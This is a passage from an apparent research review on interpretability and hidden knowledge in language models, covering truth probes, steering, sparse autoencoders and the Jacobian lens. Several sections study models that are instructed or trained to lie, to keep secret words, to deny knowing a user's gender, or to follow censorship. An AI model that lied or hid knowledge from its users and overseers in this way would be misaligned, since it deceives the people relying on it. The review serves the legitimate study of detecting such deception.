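The Steerling result provides little evidence about hidden knowledge. The hazard concepts worked best when set to zero, which switches them off, so the corrections can't have come from strengthening the idea of a hazard. Random concepts did about as well. Steerling also flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of benign cases, so its answers hardly depended on whether there was a hazard. The paper reports no probe of its activations that would show it had the information.

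Steering at layer 23 worked best. At strength 5 it had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6, which suggests that the direction itself had an effect. At strength 10 it corrected 24% of the misses and lost 6% of the correct detections, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. The gain was still growing at the highest strength they tried.

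But several features of the design make the gain hard to interpret. The researchers tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they used to compute it. They counted changes only among hazards and didn't report how many of the 256 benign cases turned into false alarms. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care more often, regardless of the case, could produce the same numbers. They also sampled the original answers at random from the model's probabilities but generated the steered ones by always taking the most probable token, which alone may have changed some answers. And because about half of the "misses" probably came from the phrase list, some corrections may be changes of wording, from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor".

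The sparse autoencoder edits changed no classifications, even at twice the normal level or with random features. This is odd because the method replaces an activation with an imperfect reconstruction, and in the steering experiment even a random direction at strength 1 changed 14 answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edits, but the edits may not have reached the model's computation. Applying the same code to a behaviour known to respond to steering would have tested this.

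The autoencoder may also have been poor. The researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases themselves, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, which isn't very sparse. The features most associated with hazards may also not be the ones that control behaviour. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and found only a weak relationship (rank correlation about 0.30) between how interpretable an autoencoder's features were and how well they worked for steering.

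### Grades of evidence

A true medical claim can be dangerous if a reader takes the result of one small trial as settled. Medical bodies therefore grade the evidence behind their recommendations. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models encode such grades and whether they state them.

The study compiled 45,134 short medical claims from six public sources and graded 20,611 of them as high, moderate, low or very low. It covered 22 openly available models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, including general, medical and reasoning-trained ones. For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of a claim, chose the layer on a separate set of claims, and tested the probe on 3,093 held-out claims. The models also rated the same claims in words, with and without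 eight worked examples in the prompt.

The probes recovered the grade to some extent in every model. Their median AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 0.718, while a control with shuffled labels scored near chance. The median probe picked the right grade 47.1% of the time, while the models' stated grades were right 22.2% of the time without examples and 21.8% with them. Tayebi Arasteh gives 25% as the rate expected from guessing.

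That baseline is too low for the probe. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the median probe. The probe learned from its training data which grades are common, but the models didn't have this information. The comparison using prompts without examples left out six of the 22 models because they gave one grade more than 80% of the time or didn't follow the format. This rule would have excluded a model that always answered "low", even though it would have beaten most of the probes.

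Rank correlation is a fairer measure, because always giving the same answer earns no credit. The probes' scores had a modest median correlation of 0.34 with the true grade, still higher than the −0.03 for the stated grades without examples and 0.08 with them.

In further controls, a classifier that saw only the words and character sequences in each claim had an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe of any of the 22 models. Adding the activations to this classifier didn't improve it for any model. Among pairs of claims with different grades, the word classifier put them in the right order more often than the probes did, by eight or nine points, however similar the claims' wording was. The probes beat a classifier built on hedging words, rare words and length by 11 points, so those three features don't account for the whole signal. But once Tayebi Arasteh removed what the word classifier could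 predict, the correlation between the probes' scores and the true grades was only 0.11 and was not significant in any model.

The probes also failed to transfer between grading systems. The labels came from three systems: those of two US expert panels, one on preventive care and one on community health programmes, and a ranking of clinical trials by quality. Probes trained on two of the systems had an average AUROC of 0.52 on the third. AUROC on new medical topics ranged from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease, and Tayebi Arasteh attributes the high scores to topics whose claims came mostly from one source.

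Much of the models' failure to state the labels may come from how the labels were assigned. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by the database's score for risk of bias and called the top band "moderate", the middle "low" and the bottom "very low". The model saw only a sentence about what the trial found, without the trial's design or the other trials' scores. A physician given only that sentence would also struggle to name the band, so a wrong answer isn't a sign that the model has knowledge it fails to express.

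Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges these weaknesses, describing the signal as "largely lexical" and saying that better prompts or a little training might narrow the gap. The study still concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they don't express, because it requires only that the signal be recoverable and unstated. That may be enough for flagging weak claims, which the probes did with a median AUROC of 0.69. But it is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because counting the words in the claim recovers the grade better than reading the model's activations.

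The study also claims that the models represent evidence strength separately from truth. On a set of claims in which the two were statistically unrelated, the direction for grade predicted truth no better than chance. But the probes identified the grade almost perfectly on this set (99.9%), far better than on any other. Its high-grade and low-grade claims came from different sources, so the grade direction may distinguish sources rather than grades. The directions for grade and truth were also at right angles, but so are most pairs of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

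Tayebi Arasteh steered six models along the grade direction and measured their stated certainty. Overall, the effect was no larger than that of steering along a random direction, and it exceeded the random effect in only three of the six models. There was little reason to expect the grade direction to control certainty, since it mostly reflects vocabulary.

### What a failed repair shows

When an edit based on a probe fails to correct a model's errors, the model may not use the information the probe found. But the edit may also have used the wrong direction, acted at the wrong layer, been too weak, or disrupted something else the model needed.

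In the triage experiment, the researchers steered along the direction from missed to caught hazards, not the one the probe detects, which separates hazards from benign cases. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.50, so the failure to correct most misses is weak evidence about whether Qwen uses the information behind the probe's 0.982. Tests of four methods on two models and one task also can't support Basu and colleagues' general conclusion that steering has "fundamental limitations" as a way to correct errors.

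*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Ming Liu, 2026) reports a better-controlled failure. It covers medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tested 29 versions of linear steering on 1,273 questions, varying the direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy.

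Unlike the triage study, this one tested whether its method worked. The same code successfully steered the model's tendency to refuse requests. In the conditions that Ming Liu examined closely, the edits also changed 38% to 56% of the answers to the medical questions, but didn't improve them. A faulty implementation therefore can't explain the failure.

The direction affected the model's answers even though steering along it failed to correct them. When Ming Liu removed it from the activations, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. A variant of the removal had a smaller effect that wasn't significant. About 88% of the direction overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers, so steering along it may disturb the computation that produces correct answers. Alternatively, the model may need this direction to reason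 correctly. A small nonlinear network trained to make the correction did slightly better than steering, with a gain of 2.8 points.

The model could answer more questions correctly than it did in a single attempt, since taking the most common answer from ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points. It could also report some of its uncertainty. When asked for a confidence percentage, it separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.635, compared with 0.610 for the probe, but asking for the percentage lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

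Whether steering works at all can depend on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that steering works best where the logit lens can already read the concept. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the logit lens's best accuracy predicted the strength of steering with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. At layer 15 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe recovered all five kinds of fact tested, but the logit lens recovered none. Steering had no effect in the middle layers but worked at layer 22.

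The sparse autoencoder in the triage study acted at layer 14 of 28, where Billa would expect simple steering to fail for many concepts. But Billa also suggests that sparse autoencoder features might succeed there, so the layer doesn't fully account for the null result. The logit lens also isn't always a reliable guide to whether steering will work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as finding an opposite. Some of them steered the model successfully even though the logit lens couldn't recover the right answer at any layer.

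Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should compare edits meant to repair a model with simpler remedies, such as prompting and fine-tuning, and check that unrelated abilities survive. Basu and colleagues tried a safety-focused prompt on Steerling but not on Qwen. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on triage records from a children's hospital. The fine-tuned model disagreed with the nurses' urgency ratings in about 26% of cases, and in about 29% to 30% when the record lacked the physical examination or vital signs. These figures aren't comparable with those of Basu and colleagues, because the task and labels differ, but they suggest that training can make this model useful at triage. The training may teach the model to use information it already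 encoded or add new information.

Researchers could test whether Qwen uses what the triage probe detects by ablating the hazard direction and checking whether the model then misses hazards it now catches. Basu and colleagues didn't run this test, and all of their edits aimed to add detections.

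## Models told or trained to say something other than what they encode

The triage study could not settle whether Qwen had the information it seemed to withhold. Researchers can reduce that uncertainty by instructing a model to answer falsely, or training it to keep a secret, and then searching its activations for a fact they already know should be there.

### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wanted to detect lies, which they define as knowingly outputting false statements, from a model's activations. They first had to explain why probes trained on plain statements so often fail on negated ones. They propose that truth takes up two directions in the activations:

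h = mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and the mean is the average activation for that set of statements. The general direction t_G separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The polarity direction t_P also separates them, but with the opposite sign for negated statements.

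Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1.5) and the mean is zero. True plain statements lie at (1, 1.5) and false ones at (−1, −1.5), so a probe trained on them learns weights proportional to (1, 1.5). It gives a true plain statement a score of 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. A true negated statement lies at (1, −1.5) and scores 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the probe classifies it as false, which is the reversal Levinstein and Herrmann found. A probe with weights (1, 0), which uses only t_G, gives both true statements a score of 1.

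Bürger and colleagues' probe, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), learns from labelled plain and negated statements. In the version that *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, one regression finds the truth direction, another finds the polarity direction, and a final classifier combines an activation's positions along both directions.

Bürger and colleagues also tested the probe on 52 scenarios in which the model itself lied. Accounts of the work report different accuracies. The conference abstract gives 82% for these lies, while the talk gives 93.8%. Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

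Bürger acknowledges in a reply to a reader that t_G may be a combination of simpler features, in which case the probe could fail on unfamiliar text. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth directions range from general ones to ones specific to a single kind of truth, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant rearranges them. This training moves the direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) so far from the others that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect it. An instruction to lie is also a form of context, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that adding context turns the truth direction by roughly a right angle in early layers, though the directions with and without context converge in the middle layers.

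### What an instruction to lie changes

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked seven models to label statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. They asked only for the label in a neutral prompt, told the model that it must always be truthful in an honest prompt, and told it in a deceptive prompt that it was a dishonest assistant and must assess the statement incorrectly. The table shows the share of correct labels on plain statements for six of the models.

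| Model | Neutral prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |

A model that lied every time would score 0%. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B followed the deceptive instruction with any consistency, and Mistral mostly ignored it, although Long and colleagues write that all the models readily follow it. Gemma-2-2B's 49% is what a model would get by giving the same answer to everything. Even the two more consistent models lied less often on less tidy claims. On one set of factual statements, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the correct label 36% of the time, and Gemma-2-9B 44%.

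Long and colleagues then probed those two models at every layer, training a separate probe for each prompt to predict the label that the prompt called for. Accuracy was high under all three prompts and peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They conclude that the factual signal remains despite the instruction and that later layers switch the output to the opposite word, but acknowledge that they ran no intervention to test this.

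Their probes can't establish it either. Under the deceptive prompt, the requested label is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detects the truth and reverses the sign does exactly as well as one that detects the planned lie. The separate training also doesn't support their statement that a single mid-layer plane predicts the label under all three prompts.

They also compared the average sparse autoencoder features under each pair of prompts. The honest and neutral prompts produced similar features at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In Llama, the features under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, and some were active almost exclusively under one of the two. But the deceptive prompt contains words that the others lack, such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", so some of the change may reflect the instruction itself rather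 than what the model does with the facts.

### Features the probe reads and features the answer depends on

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran the missing interventions on Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model plain and negated statements, always with the instruction to answer falsely, and fitted Bürger's truth direction at layer 20. The direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's own answers were correct for only 40.3% of 800 test statements.

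The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and again by how strongly a small change in the feature would move the margin between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 200 features on each list had 22 in common, and the overlap stayed at 11% to 14% for shorter lists. About 2 of the 200 would match by chance, so the lists are related, but most of the features that align best with the probe are missing from the second list.

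They then removed features that were high on both lists, which flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals hadn't simply broken it. When they ranked features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the gap was narrower, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipping 8.5%.

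Further comparisons, each averaged over five runs, make the picture less simple than the paper's title suggests:

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the strongest predicted effect on the margin | 5.4% |
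| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's direction changed almost a fifth of the answers, so the model does use something along it. But the probe's weights alone don't identify the important features. A feature contributes its activity multiplied by its alignment, so one with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 5 adds 1. The second ranking was just as poor a guide. The 12% overlap is therefore between two flawed lists and doesn't measure the share of the probe's information that the model uses.

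The direction of the flips matters more for the question of hidden knowledge. When the researchers removed 16 shared features, 90 answers changed, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. This imbalance arose partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. But the removal also flipped a larger share of its "True" answers (12%) than of its "False" ones (4%).

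The flips also made the model less truthful, lowering its accuracy from 40.3% (322 correct answers) to 33.0% (264). Each flip either corrected or spoiled an answer, so a net loss of 58 among 90 flips means that 74 spoiled a correct answer and 16 corrected a wrong one.

Removing the shared features lowered accuracy from 40%. A model has to work out the truth to lie reliably, so if these features supplied that truth, removing them should have made the lies less reliable and raised accuracy towards 50%. One explanation is that the features push the model towards answering "True" whatever the statement says, so removing them changes the answer to "False" in close cases. Another is that they do carry the truth, and had helped the model resist the instruction to lie about some true statements. Repeating the test with an honest prompt could distinguish these explanations. Removing a general push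 towards "True" would make the model more likely to answer "False" to every statement, whereas removing a truth signal would make it more likely to accept false statements.

The probe's AUROC of 0.98 is compatible with both explanations, so it can't by itself support the claim that Gemma knew a statement was false and said otherwise. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, but similar mismatches occur elsewhere. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision model to count objects. A probe could read the count from the object tokens in the last layers with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to decode from the same tokens, yet replacing them did change the answer.

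### Truth and the coming answer

A probe can also fail on a lying model because of the examples its builder chose. Dylan Jayabahu demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a small game. The system prompt states a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

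Imagine one probe that tracks the true value and another that tracks the answer the model is supposed to give:

| Speaker | True value | Answer called for | Score from the truth probe | Score from the answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | low | low |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | high | high |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | low | high |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | high | low |

The two probes give identical scores for allies, so someone who trains and tests a probe only on honest conversations can't tell which one they have built. On rival trials, the truth probe has an AUROC of 1, while the answer probe ranks every case backwards and has an AUROC of 0. For any probe trained only on allies, the AUROCs for truth and for the required answer add up to 1 on rival trials. A truth AUROC near 0 may therefore mean that the probe is reading the answer the model is about to give, even though it looks as if the model has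 hidden or lost the truth.

The remedy is to train on all four rows with the true value as the label. A probe that reads only the answer then gets the rival rows wrong. Adding information about the speaker doesn't help, because a higher answer has to raise the score on the ally rows and lower it on the rival rows, and no single weight can do both. To fit all four rows, the probe needs a feature that follows the true value itself.

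Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a truthful answer to an ally, 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and penalties for lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth. The trained model lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, while the probe trained on both groups scored 1.000 in all three. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so its advantage may not come entirely from separating the two labels. In earlier layers, the ally-trained probe identified the true value correctly, and its predictions reversed only in later layers.

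In a second experiment, Jayabahu left the weights of Llama-3.1-8B unchanged, gave it 14 different instructions to deceive rivals, and trained a new probe for each instruction on ally trials only. On rival trials, these probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once under another instruction and then kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, which suggests that the truth was still decodable where the new probes failed. For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, though both had scored perfectly on ally trials.

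The previous two studies have the same ambiguity in the opposite direction. Long and colleagues trained their deceptive-prompt probes only on cases like the two rival rows, as did Tiwari and colleagues, so probes that read the requested lie and reversed it would also fit their data.

Jayabahu's mixed probe doesn't show that the model believes anything about the flag. The prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a retained copy, and it already succeeds at layer 4. In a harder version, the model has to infer the value by comparing two quantities. There, a probe on an instructed Gemma model's activations did no better than chance up to layer 16 and was perfect at later layers, so it seems to detect something the model has computed. But that model lied to only 54.5% of rivals in one run, and every attempt to train a model to lie reliably in the harder game failed.

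The steering tests also give little sign that the model uses what the mixed probe reads. In the Gemma model trained to lie, adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the push was 1.35 times the typical length of an activation. In a Qwen model, a push of 2.18 times the typical length made 56.9% of answers truthful when the true value was 1. In a Gemma model that had only been instructed to lie, the mixed direction moved the truthful share between 36.5% and 52.4% when the value was 1 and left it at zero when the value was 0. The ally-trained direction moved the share for value 1 between 16.1% and 92.9%. The mixed direction therefore read the truth better but controlled the answer less, much as Emneby and colleagues found with birth years. Because every trial received the same push, the changes may only reflect a bias towards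 answering "1".

Mixed training also requires examples in which the model lies and the researcher knows the truth. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples.

### Models that keep a secret word

A model told to lie has the truth in its prompt or its general knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the board game Taboo, each giving hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without ever saying it. Here the word is in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. Since the hints depend on the word, the model must use it in some form.

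| Method | Correct guesses | Models whose word came out at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Elaborate trick prompts | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Starting the reply with "My secret word is" | 2.0% | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 57.5% | 70% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, top word | 16.5% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 12.0% | 35% |

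The logit lens at layer 32 often showed the secret word while the model was describing it. For 75% of the models, the word was among the lens's top five at least once. The models wouldn't name the word when asked, but two of the five methods that use only the model's output did better than the logit lens on most measures. One got the model to say the word by writing the first few words of its reply after three turns of the game, and the other had another model guess the word from the hints.

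Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added two other kinds of secret in a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One model obeyed an encoded instruction while refusing to reveal it, and another answered as if it knew the user's gender while denying that it knew. They gave the output of each reading tool to a smaller model, which had to guess the secret. Writing the start of the secret-keeping model's reply, or having that model write the user's next message, revealed these two secrets more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less.

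On the secret-word model, nearly every tool failed when the prompt demanded the word outright. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a request without using the secret, leaving little trace of it in the activations. A fact can therefore be stored in the model's weights and affect its hints, yet be absent from the activations behind a particular refusal. They also found that an earlier draft had overstated how well the tools worked, because the training data for the secret-word and gender models contained only secret-keeping conversations, which biased the activations towards the secret. Mixing in ten times as many unrelated examples removed the tools' advantage on the secret-word model. The models in the first paper were also trained only on the game, so the logit lens results in the table may be too high.

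All of these secrets are artificial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which is evidence that they have the information.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, added linear probes to the Taboo experiment. They trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B on five secret words. Half of the versions gave hints, and the other half also learned to refuse requests for the word. A probe identified the secret word, or the absence of one, with over 98% accuracy in every setting, compared with 16.7% for guessing. This held even when the model was answering arithmetic questions or when every version gave the same neutral reply.

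They also tested whether the word could be read out in the model's own vocabulary, by subtracting the original model's average activation from the trained model's and applying the logit lens to the difference. The word ranked near the top when a model was giving hints. It ranked much lower when a model refused or answered an unrelated question, and in some settings no better than a shuffled control.

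The probe's near-perfect score may overstate its ability to detect the word, because examples from the same trained model appeared in both the training and test sets. The probe could therefore succeed by identifying which model produced the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this, but they also report that probes trained on one version transferred to versions with other training recipes, which is better evidence that the activations contain information tied to the word.

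Their main subject is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An ordinary oracle, trained on the original Qwen model, named the secret word from 93% of the hint-giving activations. Training an oracle on the activations of a secret-keeping model made it worse at reading that model. Among the models that gave hints and had trained only on the game, the ordinary oracle recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

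The oracle's own activations show where the word went. The table gives the word's median rank when the researchers applied the oracle's output layer to its last probed hidden state, while it was reading activations from a hint-giving model:

| Secret word | Ordinary oracle | Oracle trained on that secret |
|---|---|---|
| book | 1 | 97 |
| flag | 1 | 247 |
| leaf | 3 | 8,788 |
| moon | 1 | 267 |
| wave | 2 | 252 |

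A linear probe on the same layer of the specially trained oracles still identified the secret word 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the ordinary oracle. These figures are for all five words combined, but even if every error fell on the oracle's own word, the probe would have identified that word in about 65% of cases. As before, the probe may be recognising the models rather than the words, because only two models carried each word.

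Bersia and Gaintseva got firmer evidence by undoing the oracle's extra training in a few layers at a time and leaving the rest in place. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word most consistently, while undoing it in the early layers didn't help. The oracle therefore had enough information to name the word, but its training had changed how the middle layers passed that information on to the output.

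## Information a model uses without putting it into words: line lengths and unspoken steps

Models also use information they don't state, even when nobody has told or trained them to hide it. For example, to continue text wrapped at a fixed width, a model has to predict each line break, which depends on how many characters the line already contains. Earlier research had shown that language models keep this count internally. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when someone asks for the count. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

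### The Jacobian lens

The researchers needed to separate the information a model is ready to put into words from everything else in its activations. A linear probe can't do this, because it finds anything that correlates with its labels. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates which words the model would become more likely to output, immediately or later in the text, if an activation changed slightly.

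The method starts with an activation h at one layer and token position t. A small change to h passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activations at t and every later position t′. For very small changes, the effect is nearly linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per unit change in one number of h.

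The effect also depends on the surrounding text. The researchers therefore average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training data:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t), over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

They then multiply the activation by J and apply the model's own output layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the output matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before W. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

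Averaging the Jacobian over prompts can cancel effects specific to one context, as a toy case with two-number activations shows. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) on one prompt, and rows (1, −4) and (0, 1) on another. The context-specific 4 and −4 cancel, so the average, J, has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it maps an activation of (2, 1) to (2, 1). If the output weights are (1, 1) for "spider" and (−1, 0) for "piano", and the rescaling is left out, "spider" scores 3 and "piano" scores −2. The second prompt's Jacobian alone would have mapped the activation to (−2, 1), giving "spider" −1 and "piano" 2.

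The logit lens is the same calculation without J, which translates from an intermediate layer's format to the final layer's. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens recovered the concept more reliably on all six, but only modestly so on two.

### What the J-space is

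At each layer, the lens assigns one direction to every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining these directions freely could produce any activation, and the combination would mean nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25. For example, three arrows drawn from the centre of a page, 120 degrees apart, can be scaled and added to reach any point on it. If only one arrow can be used at a time, the reachable points are limited to three lines.

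The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point that satisfies this rule, and the remainder lies outside J-space. The component accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The same units carry both parts, so the component isn't a separate store or a dedicated group of neurons. Unlike the reasoning that some models write out before answering, it exists only in the activations.

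The lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows the token the model is about to output. The interesting contents appear in between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

To test whether the model uses these contents, the researchers measure how much of each of two J-lens directions an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

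In one experiment, Claude was asked to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and Claude said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped in "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby". They also computed a fuller representation of each concept from ordinary activations and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same magnitude. This supports the view that the model draws on the J-space part of an activation when it reports what it is thinking of.

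Gurnee and colleagues go further and call the J-space a global workspace. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace in the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. Their claim is about access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

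### Counting characters

For the line-length experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages with line breaks at a regular width and set one of three tasks: continue the passage, state the length of a line in characters, or give the first letter of that number. They then swapped every number from 40 to 49 in the J-space with the corresponding number from 60 to 69, at every token position. This is what happened with one passage:

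| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Original output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Wraps at about the right column | Wraps at the same column |
| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Across 11 passages, the unmodified model performed all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Both kinds of stated answer reliably changed to match the swap, but the line breaks did not. The swap was somewhat imprecise, since it should have changed 46 to 66 but Claude said 65. This may be because neighbouring numbers often appear together in the lens.

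The unchanged wrap point is weak evidence because the J-space held no numbers when Claude was only continuing the passage, which left the swap almost nothing to exchange. The better evidence is that Claude wrapped the text correctly while no number showed up in the lens, so it must have been using the count in some other form.

Claude therefore uses the count and can also report it when asked. In the cases in earlier sections, the model's answer was wrong or missing. Here, the question changes the form in which the model holds the information. Gurnee and colleagues compare the wrapping task with blindsight, but a person with blindsight still denies seeing the stimulus when asked about it.

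Grammar follows a similar pattern. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, Claude chose "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens anywhere in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, Claude answered correctly, and words related to "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage.

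A further experiment used linear probes for properties such as verb tense and programming language, with the J-space component of each probe removed. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens's ranking. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-space, but the probe for Python code barely moved. A probe and the J-lens can thus disagree about the same activation without either being faulty, because the probe detects properties of the text while the J-space reflects what Claude was asked to imagine.

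### The language of a passage

The count was missing from the J-space during wrapping, so that experiment couldn't test whether a model ignores information that is there. A second one could. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped the name of that language for another in the J-space. For a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" exchanged for "French", the results were:

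| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Over eight passages, Claude's stated answers and inferences changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while its continuations and its detection of the switch to French hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. Claude therefore had "Spanish" available in the J-space while continuing the passage, but didn't depend on it.

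Continuation might survive for a simpler reason. The researchers made the swap at the question's tokens and not in the passage, so Claude could still read a page of Spanish words through its attention layers. The experiment shows that writing Spanish doesn't depend on the name "Spanish" at those positions, but other parts of the J-space might still contribute.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks a model can still do after such swaps "automatic" and the others "flexible", but they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. They suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of "automatic" in a language model. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, so the finding would be informative only for tasks that people have independent reasons to call automatic.

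### Unspoken steps and the probes that find them

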